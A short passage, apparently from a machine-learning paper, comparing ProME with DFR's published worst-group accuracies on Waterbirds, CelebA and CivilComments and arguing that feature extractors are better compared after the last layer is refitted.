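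This makes it harder to credit ProME's overall results to better features. ProME beat DFR's published results by 0.2 points on Waterbirds (93.1%), 1.0 on CelebA (89.3%) and 8.6 on CivilComments (78.7%). The lead on CivilComments is large, but the two methods used different training procedures, and the first-stage variants hardly differed on that dataset after repair.

Choosing among saved extractors may matter more. On CelebA, a single saved extractor reached 86.9% after repair, while fitting a new last layer to each of several and choosing the best on validation data gave 89.3%. Anyone replacing the last layer should therefore compare extractors after fitting the new layer, because the original classifier's accuracy can be a poor guide to which is best.
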